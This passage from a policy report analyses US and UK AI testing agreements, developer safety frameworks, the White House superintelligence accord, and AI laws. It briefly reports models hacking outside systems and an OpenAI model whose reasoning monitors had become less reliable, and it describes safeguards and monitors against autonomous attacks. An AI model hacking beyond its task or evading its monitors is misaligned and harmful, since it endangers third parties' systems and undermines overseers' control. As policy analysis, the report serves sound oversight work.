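A worrying result can also have no effect on a release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the same month that the model succeeded in every run on UK AISI's hardest range. This may have been reasonable, since the institute had tested the model without the safeguards that apply to customers. But neither the British memoranda nor NIST's announcements require a developer to explain why it went ahead. A developer could reply in writing to each serious finding, saying whether it had fixed the problem, disputed the finding or accepted the risk. This would take little work and would show officials which warnings the company had ignored.

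Political requests have delayed and restricted access to models more than any published test result has. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reported in June, for example, that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved users. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Sam Altman wrote on the day of the preview that the company had planned to open the model to everyone. OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do, but nobody has disclosed a test that the model failed.

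The order also contains no criteria for choosing who gets a restricted model. The Center for American Progress warns that officials could secretly give one political party early access before an election and refuse the other. This case is hypothetical, but the party refused access would have no published standard to cite if it objected.

Liu's memo also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners after public comment, at an initial cost of about $2.5 million. An applicant would have to show that it does important work for critical infrastructure, can protect the model and will keep records of its use. The security benefit would also have to match the commercial advantage the applicant gained, and a business relationship with the developer could not be the basis for selection. A small water company could then check whether it qualified, rather than depend on the government or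 OpenAI already knowing about it.

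## How do the arrangements fit with developers' own safety frameworks?

A developer safety framework is a company's published policy linking levels of capability to the protections it will apply. When a government test finds something alarming, the developer decides how to respond, usually under its own framework. Government tests can supply evidence for these decisions, but no published testing agreement requires a company to follow its framework or stops it from changing the parts it no longer wants to follow.

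### How a framework works

Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help people make chemical weapons. Its framework sets a threshold in advance, such as the ability to give significant help to someone with an undergraduate science degree. Staff test the model for that ability during development. If the model reaches the threshold, or staff can't rule out that it has, the company adds the protections the framework calls for, such as classifiers that block dangerous answers and tighter security around the weights. Senior people then decide whether those protections are good enough to go ahead.

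Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. It has four thresholds. The first is helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapons, and the second is replacing the rare experts needed to design new ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading towards a catastrophe. Anthropic's models would cross the fourth, on automated research, if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation seemed to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

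Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. The chief executive and a staff member called the "responsible scaling officer" make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on how much risk other companies' models already create, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

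OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership decides, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In August 2026, the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

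Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". Its tests include an earlier alert threshold, meant to give the company time to prepare before a model reaches one of these levels. Internal governance bodies approve the response. Google published the framework's third version in September 2025, its second revision in 16 months, so some details may have changed again by late 2026.

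All three frameworks leave the final decision to the company that wants to sell the model. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Even if a framework requires staff to raise concerns, executives can still decide not to act on them.

### Three approaches to hacking

The frameworks differ most on hacking, which is the danger that the American government cares about most.

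| Framework | Cyber level | What the model can do | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | Not defined | Nothing specific to hacking |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | Remove a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Have adequate safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal | Have adequate safeguards during development as well |
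| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help attackers enough to add severe harm from high-impact attacks | Protect the weights better and make a case for the safeguards before release |

OpenAI's levels describe abilities, which a tester can look for directly. Google's depends on an estimate of real-world harm, which is harder to check.

The gap in Anthropic's policy is surprising, since it was the company's Mythos models that alarmed Washington. Anthropic kept those models from the general public, though none of the policy's four thresholds required it to. Anthropic says that the policy covers only the catastrophic risks the company prioritises most and that other policies deal with the rest. That choice is defensible, but it leaves officials with no published Anthropic level to compare with OpenAI's "Critical".

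### Where frameworks and government tests meet

Government test results can inform a company's rating. An outside opinion is most useful when a model is close to a threshold, because the rating is then harder to make. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A government can also test for threats the company doesn't know about, such as attacks that only its intelligence agencies have seen. The company can still disagree with the government's result and keep its own rating.

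A government could also use a company's own levels to set its threshold, for example by reviewing every model that its developer rates High for hacking. The developer would know which models faced review, and officials wouldn't have to write a definition. Which models were covered would depend on the level chosen. OpenAI released its first High model in February 2026, and it also rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. In June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A threshold at "High" would have covered that model, but one at "Critical" would not. Neither threshold would have covered Mythos 5, because Anthropic has no such level.

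Using a company's own risk levels to decide how much government review a model gets would also give the company a reason to rate its models lower. A developer two weeks from launch might avoid a High rating if it meant 30 more days of review. The NSA's classified tests avoid this problem, though officials could still use a company's rating as one of several grounds for asking to see a model.

Third, a framework may promise to give the government information. Google's says the company aims to share information with the authorities if it judges that a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material" risk to public safety. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised to notify the US government when a model needed protections above the company's basic standard. The current version omits that promise, but it promises to tell policymakers about specific biological and chemical threats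 once a model can help design new weapons.

Anthropic made wider promises to the US government after the Fable 5 dispute, including expanded early access and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. It announced them on 30 June, but the new version of its scaling policy, which took effect eight days later, does not include them. An employee's report of a breach of the policy would trigger an internal investigation, but the policy creates no such procedure for a broken promise to the government.

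### GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's Astra was the first model that the company rated Critical, and it tested most parts of the system.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. Announcing a possible rating before confirming it was good practice, because the company applied protections while it was still unsure and outsiders knew what to look for.

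By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to confirm the rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that some answers had been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra took over a computer when the user had only opened a web file in a hardened browser. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

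These results are impressive, but they fit only part of the definition. A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" hardened systems or carry out a novel attack from start to finish with only a general goal. For the first condition, OpenAI described one browser and one operating system in detail. Its post included no example of the second.

UK AISI, which has nothing to gain from Astra's reputation, supplied some evidence on the second condition. Astra was given only an objective on the Zero Energy range and succeeded in every completed run.

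But AISI published this result in December, three months after the release. OpenAI may have seen some of AISI's findings earlier, but it based its September announcement on its own tests.

The rating required OpenAI to guard against criminals using Astra and against Astra attacking systems on its own. To limit criminal use, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring had to handle the rest. To guard against Astra launching its own attacks, OpenAI added monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

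OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating and less than four weeks after its first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. Everyone else got a version that was more likely to interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to security.

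It is hard to say whether OpenAI met its own requirement, because the framework asks for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but sets no numerical threshold. One of the new protections depended on reading the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged had become a less reliable guide to its behaviour. OpenAI replies that the model was also less likely to misbehave and that monitoring was only a second layer of protection. AISI's result on the range can't settle the question because the model was tested without the cyber safeguards.

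The consequences of the Critical label had also become less drastic before any model received it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critic describes Critical in the original 2023 framework as a level at which the company should stop training and ideally go back to an earlier version. The current framework replaces that rule with a judgement about whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough for it to continue. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 rule applied to the risk that remained after protections.

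### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more controversial change. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which has no such general promise.

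In its new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that can automate AI research, for instance, it recommends that a developer show that even the best-equipped governments couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security. It hopes to meet the higher standard, but writes that it "cannot commit" to doing so alone.

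Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on every developer. Suppose Anthropic stopped for six months to improve its security while two competitors continued with weaker protections. The competitors' models would determine the level of risk, and Anthropic would have less money and influence to improve matters. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

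Anthropic still makes two promises to delay, both of which apply only to models that can automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case for safety. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make a convincing case for safety, it will wait if necessary to match their protections. Neither promise covers a close competitor with poor safeguards, or one whose safeguards Anthropic can't judge. That is probably the most likely situation, and the one where commercial pressure to keep going would be greatest.

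Critics argue that a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing is expensive. Anthropic withdrew its promise before anyone had tested it, and two weeks after admitting how hard it had become to rule out that a model had crossed one of its own thresholds. The timing looks awkward, though it doesn't prove a motive. Any developer could make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all did, nobody would stop first. In November the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against AI risks, and its chair, Max Tegmark, attacked Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

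Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a long pause but weaker for a short one, since the company could have delayed for a few weeks without losing its place in the industry. It could have kept the promise and added an exception for when a competitor was actually advancing quickly with poor safeguards. OpenAI did something similar in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. However, nobody could have enforced Anthropic's old promise, and a company that expects to break a commitment does better to say so in advance.

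Anthropic made explicit in April that it remained free to pause, and it later did. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is good evidence that the company didn't give up on caution when it dropped its promise. But it did give up a commitment that covered training as well as release and set a condition it had to meet before continuing, whereas it can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

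Smaller revisions also matter. Anthropic changed version 3 of its policy four times between February and July. The July revision specified that steady AI progress would not cross the automated research threshold, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help. This fits the threshold's purpose of detecting runaway acceleration, but makes the threshold harder to reach. Other revisions made the policy stricter. In April, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report.

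### Would an agreement with a government have prevented the change?

The agreements probably do not hold developers to their own safety frameworks. Anthropic had agreements with both the American and British governments when it changed its promise to pause in February 2026, and neither government is known to have objected. Nothing public about either agreement suggests that it covers the company's internal rules. The US government also had little reason to defend that promise, because its stated priorities were speed and competition with China.

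An agreement requiring Anthropic to keep its policy unchanged for two years, with penalties for weakening it, might have helped. But a company facing that clause would probably have written a vaguer policy, and no developer can predict what protections it will need in two years.

Advance notice seems more realistic. Under Anthropic's policy, the company will publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning. A testing agreement could provide for 30 days' notice of any change that lowers a protection or raises a threshold, and let the government's scientists comment publicly. Anthropic could still have gone ahead in February, but it would have had to answer those comments first.

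An agreement covering several developers would come closer to addressing the problem Anthropic describes. If the company can't pause because its competitors won't, a separate deal between Anthropic and one government doesn't change what those competitors do.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, but it doesn't require any of them to pause. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

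The accord calls for four layers of control, according to Mascellino. First, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems. Third, an independent outsider should assess the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them.

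The September text set no dates. The White House published the deadlines below on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| What each company is to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | End of 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | End of 2026 |
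| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee | End of January 2027 |

A company has to hire its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to check it against. Each company also appears to write its own standards, so an auditor could find that a developer had fully complied with weak ones. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

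The accord still adds something to the companies' frameworks. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. In other cases, a review is required only if the trust asks for one. The policy's yearly outside check looks at whether the company followed its procedures and explicitly doesn't judge the results. An auditor under the accord is supposed to find out whether the controls work, whatever level the model has reached. This could be a real improvement if the auditors get good access. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic has gone further by bringing in embedded evaluators and promising them the same kind of access as employees.

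The board committee could also matter, because Anthropic's policy normally lets two executives decide and tell the board afterwards. Under the accord, directors should hear from both the executives and the auditors who have checked their work.

The accord sets no capability levels, though, and doesn't define when a company should hold back a model, which leaves the central decisions to the companies' frameworks. It also does little to connect those frameworks to government testing. The auditors give their findings to the company's board, and the reported terms don't entitle CAISI or the NSA to see them. A government tester could therefore spend a week looking for a weakness in a model's safeguards that an auditor had already described to the board.

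The companies choose their own auditors, a practice that went wrong in Gujarat. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and according to the text, the measures might one day become law.

The accord names no penalty, and officials announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball. A company that had hired nobody by 31 December would have broken a promise to the president, who might find ways outside the accord to punish it.

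## What are the risks of agreements made quickly under political pressure?

The US government developed its testing terms in ten weeks, between a cancelled signing on 21 May 2026 and 31 July, when the framework was finished but not published. The rush explains some of the framework's faults, such as the small number of companies that officials consulted. Keeping the framework secret has probably done more harm than the rush, because outsiders can't find mistakes in it and businesses can't plan. More time would not have fixed the lack of enforcement, which is also missing from agreements made less hurriedly.

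### Ten weeks of drafting

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the leaders were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). The draft order gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release.

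When he postponed signing the AI executive order, Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of it and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. His adviser David Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk had all spoken to him since Wednesday night, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks reportedly passed on an industry fear that voluntary review could become licensing. OpenAI reportedly supported the order, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026). In Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), some sources attributed the delay to several chief executives being unable to attend. Both explanations could be true, but a scheduling problem wouldn't explain why the review period then shrank.

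Senior aides persuaded Trump that he couldn't put off a framework indefinitely, according to the University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. He approved a new version on the night of Monday 1 June and signed it the next day. It cut the review from 90 days to 30 and changed little else. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. So the lobbying seems to have shortened the review but not to have created the order's other gaps.

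There is a decent argument for 30-day reviews over 90-day ones. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out that developers recently released six models in three months. At that rate, officials would be examining about six models at any one time under 90-day reviews, but only about two under 30-day reviews. The shorter reviews would, however, leave little time to fix problems.

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to write the framework. For almost half of that time, they were also negotiating with Anthropic over Fable 5 or with OpenAI over GPT-5.6. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI submitted edits to a draft in late July, according to a Politico report cited in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026). The final document is dated 31 July, so officials had perhaps a week or two to consider the edits. Agencies usually accept public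 comments on an ordinary proposed regulation for 30 to 60 days.

On 3 August the White House announced that it had met the deadline, but it didn't disclose what was in the framework. An official told Axios that the government wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone even if it was unclassified. The next day, according to Semafor, officials told companies that they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework, although they didn't plan to release the text.

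### Vague terms

Drafters short of time tend to leave hard questions for later, when the more powerful side gets to answer them. The August framework reportedly does not define "state of the art" or "national security risk," so a company that disagrees with officials about whether its model is covered has no clear wording to rely on.

Lack of time explains only part of this. In May an industry source asked Axios whether a company that had given Washington a model for up to 90 days could still share it with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests. In October Conner still listed that question as open. Officials had almost five months to answer it, so they may have disagreed among themselves or preferred not to commit. The same source also questioned why the Treasury should have a leading role in work that usually belongs to CISA and NIST, but the signed order still gave it that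 role.

Officials could have settled in one sentence which office a developer should contact and whether Britain may test a model too. New models don't change the answer to either question, but they do quickly make descriptions of the technology out of date, which is the best defence of vague terms. A precise description of the state of the art in June would have been out of date by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

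### What secrecy costs

Officials can correct mistakes in a rushed agreement if someone points them out. That is unlikely to happen often when the only outsiders who have read the agreement are companies that need the government's goodwill.

Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in the lawsuit to obtain the framework, argues that the executive order classifies only the method for identifying covered models, not the framework, and that officials had already shown the framework to private companies. The government cited national security when it refused to release the framework in October, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the document in the meantime, or the official's remark may have been imprecise.

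Protect Democracy also asked what legal authority the framework rests on. The government identified one relevant record, a draft of the executive order dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing. It withheld the draft under an exemption for internal deliberation and legal advice, according to Bot Mutiny. The public therefore still doesn't know which laws officials think authorize the framework.

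Some of the withholding is easy to defend. Of the 30 records, 28 identify trusted partners, and the government says it drew those names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. Such lists are valuable to competitors, but that argument doesn't apply to the seven-page framework. Officials could presumably have removed the parts that would help an attacker and published the rest, but they said they couldn't release any of it.

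*Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026), a sworn statement for the lawsuit, gives the best account of how secrecy harms a business. Rothrock runs Legion, a small company that uses frontier models to build software for litigators. On 12 June, he discovered mid-project that Fable 5 was no longer available. He says that if Legion had already launched a product that depended on the model, the product would have gone offline immediately.

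Rothrock now has to decide whether to take engineers off new products to build backups in case Legion loses Fable again. He can't tell whether that would be prudent or wasteful, because he can't read the rules. A business can plan around strict rules, he writes, but "cannot plan around rules it cannot see". Rothrock isn't neutral, since Legion had sued over the June directive, but he is well placed to describe his own costs. Publishing the framework might not have helped him much, though, because Legion lost Fable to export controls, and nothing reported about the framework limits when officials can use them.

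In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation said of the framework, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," according to Nolan. In September, 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked Trump to publish it. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts, but wanted to see the standards, the structure and how the process works. They also pointed out that Congress was trying to write AI legislation without knowing what the administration had already arranged.

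### Who gained from being in the room?

A company that helps write a rule can suggest terms it already meets. It also learns the rule before its competitors and can plan its launches accordingly. The September letter warns that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench their models and lead to "regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it.

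Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on the draft, while smaller and open-source companies were mostly left out of the discussions, according to Gold. Even some companies that work with open-weight models don't know whether they could submit one, Nolan reports. Rothrock worries about customers as well as developers. About 100 organisations reportedly get covered models early, and he can't find out whether Legion's competitors are among them or how to apply.

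This shows that access was unequal, but not that the three developers used it to shape the rules in their favor. Nobody has published the developers' edits. The framework also puts most of its burden on them, since many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside it, according to Axios. A small developer that never has to hand over a model has lost little by missing the meeting, unless its customers start to prefer models that look government-approved.

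Officials also had good reason to consult those three companies first. They were the most likely to be covered, and two of them had just spent weeks negotiating releases with the government, so a draft that ignored their experience would have been worse. But this does not justify consulting only them. The administration said it was engaging with "many more" companies, though most of those saw the framework only after it was finished.

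The phone calls in May may be a better example of privileged access. Zuckerberg and Musk reached the president within hours of the signing, which a small developer with the same objections couldn't have done, and the review period fell by two-thirds. When the framework appeared, it exempted open-weight models, which Meta has long published, and reporters' sources thought that both men's companies might not have to take part. No public evidence connects the calls to those terms.

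### Was participation voluntary?

The Trump administration says that participation was voluntary, and its executive order disclaims any compulsory licensing. Axios noted in July that Trump had not invoked the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to make developers report safety information. Many Republicans and companies considered Biden's use of the law an overreach. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have required licences without authority from Congress.

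A company's agreement means less if the government can punish the company for refusing. By the end of June 2026, every developer had seen two examples of what officials could do.

In March the Pentagon put pressure on Anthropic by declaring it a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over limits on how the military could use its models. No American company had received that label before, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The label mainly threatens a company's government business. A national security directive on 5 June put similar pressure on the rest of the industry by requiring agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology.

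The other was the use of export controls a week later, which threatened far more revenue because Anthropic lost every Fable 5 customer within hours. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $100 million by declining a 30-day review and launching early, but a shutdown would cost it $500 million in lost sales and customers. Declining would make sense only if the developer thought the chance of a shutdown was below 20%. It could do this calculation itself, so officials wouldn't need to threaten it.

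The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the export controls "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models" and points out that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 two weeks later, at the government's request. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that one president can decide such matters in secret, without clear rules, disclosure or court review.

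Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market critic of the administration, told Semafor that it seemed "destined to give us something far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden had. The framework is less burdensome on paper, because it is voluntary and Biden's reporting rules were compulsory. But Thierer has a point about how the government has behaved in practice, since Biden's order never took a product off the market.

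Both critics are more persuasive about releases than about testing. Neither measure punished a company for refusing a test. The Pentagon's dispute was about military use, and Anthropic had let government testers examine Fable 5 before launch. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have offered models for testing since 2024, long before either threat. They would probably have continued without the threats. In June, OpenAI went further and let officials influence who could buy its model and when.

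The law offers limited protection against this kind of pressure because courts are slow. Legion challenged the directive on 23 June and asked for an emergency order. The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case. A developer with a strong legal argument could lose weeks of sales before a judge rules on it.

### Temporary terms and lasting powers

Hastily written terms can remain in place after the emergency that produced them has ended. Companies hire staff to comply with them, officials get used to the influence the terms give them, and legislators looking for a model find one already in use. The James Madison Institute's main concern is that a regulatory "choke point", however well intended, will become a tool of political power for whichever administration inherits it.

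There are some early signs of this. Officials have considered giving September's voluntary accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The Commerce Department has also used export controls on a released model once, which gives later administrations a precedent.

The terms have not been permanent, though. Trump rescinded Biden's order, and CAISI renegotiated its first agreements within two years. Mitchell reported that on 4 August, when the framework was four days old, officials told companies they might extend it to open-weight models.

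Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argues that American policy is too volatile. In early June, for example, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiations, but US export controls cut off that access days later. The institute says such reversals confuse markets, deter investors and weaken the cooperation that countries would need in a crisis.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand made a similar argument about customers in the August letter that four other Democratic senators signed. She warned that foreign buyers "will plan around that uncertainty" by turning to Chinese models. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Gioino that price and the freedom to adapt the models matter more, but he agreed that American unpredictability made the problem worse.

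Chatham House and the James Madison Institute could both be right, because the rules can keep changing while the government's power to intervene remains. An end date would help with both problems. Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind lasts 36 months, so the two sides know when the terms expire and must decide whether to renew them.

### The case for moving fast

Waiting also has risks. Between April and November 2026, the best models went from sometimes beating UK AISI's simulated small-company network to beating a much harder one every time. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to become law, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to August 2024. ChatGPT appeared halfway through, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. A government that waited for a complete law might have had nothing in place for several generations of models.

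Frazier and Rozenshtein made this case on 26 May, while the order was still on hold. They acknowledged that early review had drawbacks, including delay and the chance for officials to pick favourites, but thought it was still worthwhile. They warned that without a settled process, the White House would respond to a serious cyber threat with whatever it could put together "under immense political pressure", which would lead to overreach. On 12 June, the Commerce Department shut down Fable 5.

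The shutdown partly supports their prediction. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because officials had used neither formal tests nor agreed thresholds. Trump had signed the order ten days before the shutdown, but nobody had built the process it called for. Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under Biden, told Axios that the administration's efforts to set rules were right "given where things are", but that the country should never have been in that position.

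One of the best arguments for acting quickly is that officials can revise a rough agreement later, and the discussion of open-weight models shows that they were willing to. Secrecy weakens this argument because officials need to hear what isn't working, and only a few companies know the terms well enough to tell them.

### Would more time have helped?

The voluntary commitments that developers made to the Biden White House from July 2023 are a useful comparison because they were public and outsiders could check them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on eight commitments, giving credit for what each company had publicly disclosed.

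OpenAI scored highest of the 16 companies, at 83%, while the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. A zero means that the public had no evidence that a company had kept its promise. It doesn't prove that the company broke it, because even one with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it. Nobody can yet score companies on the September 2026 accord, because its first deadlines fall at the end of the year.

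Comparing four American and British arrangements helps to separate the effects of haste from those of secrecy and weak enforcement.

| Arrangement | Known deadline | Text public? | Known penalty for breach | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | None | Yes | None | Most companies disclosed nothing to show that they protected their weights |
| US agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, 2024 | None | No | None | Outsiders can't tell what the companies promised |
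| UK memorandum with Anthropic, 2025 | None | Yes | None | Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without UK AISI testing it first |
| White House framework, 2026 | 60 days | No | None | In September companies still didn't know how to submit a model |

Of the four arrangements, only the last, the White House framework, had a known deadline, but all four have problems. The British memorandum, for example, was public and had no known deadline, yet Anthropic could skip a test without breaking it. More time would probably have given the White House framework clearer instructions and a wider range of comments, but it wouldn't have made officials publish the text or given anyone a way to enforce it.

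If officials had released an unclassified version of the draft in late July and taken comments for two weeks, they would have missed their deadline by only about that long. Testing could have continued in the meantime because developers were already submitting models without the framework.

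## What could replace or supplement one-to-one agreements?

A good law would fix several faults of one-to-one agreements, because it would be public, cover every developer above the same threshold and carry penalties. But the laws passed so far mostly require developers to test their own models and report the results. Only the EU's law lets officials demand access to a model, and it doesn't guarantee that a government will test the model before release, so governments still depend on the agreements for that testing.

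### Laws in Europe, California and New York

| Law | Who is covered | Access for officials | Who grades | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", normally those above 10²⁵ operations | The Commission can demand access to a model | The developer, usually with outside evaluators under the code of practice; the Commission can also evaluate | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal of the model |
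| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Reports only | The developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same large developers | Reports only | The developer | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, secure the model and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market.

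Developers that sign the code of practice agree to write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each new model and normally have independent evaluators test it. They can skip the outside test if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

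The Act partly solves the problem UK AISI had with Mythos 5.1, when Anthropic could exclude the institute without breaking any published promise. A developer that refused a formal request from the Commission would risk a fine, which could reach €600 million for a company with yearly sales of €20 billion.

But this power is meant for investigations, not routine testing. The Commission can evaluate a model if the company's documents don't settle whether the company has complied, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The AI Office might therefore first test a model months after its release. A developer can also keep a model out of Europe, and American export controls can force it to. By early December the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, so there is very little evidence of how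 well they work.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. None of the published testing agreements requires this. With each new frontier model, developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how much outsiders were involved, though the law doesn't require them to involve any. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

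The company still writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But because the framework is public, outsiders can check whether the company follows it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Only California's attorney general can sue over such a violation, and the penalty of $1 million per violation is small for OpenAI.

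New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas SB 53 normally allows 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

### The FRONTIER Act

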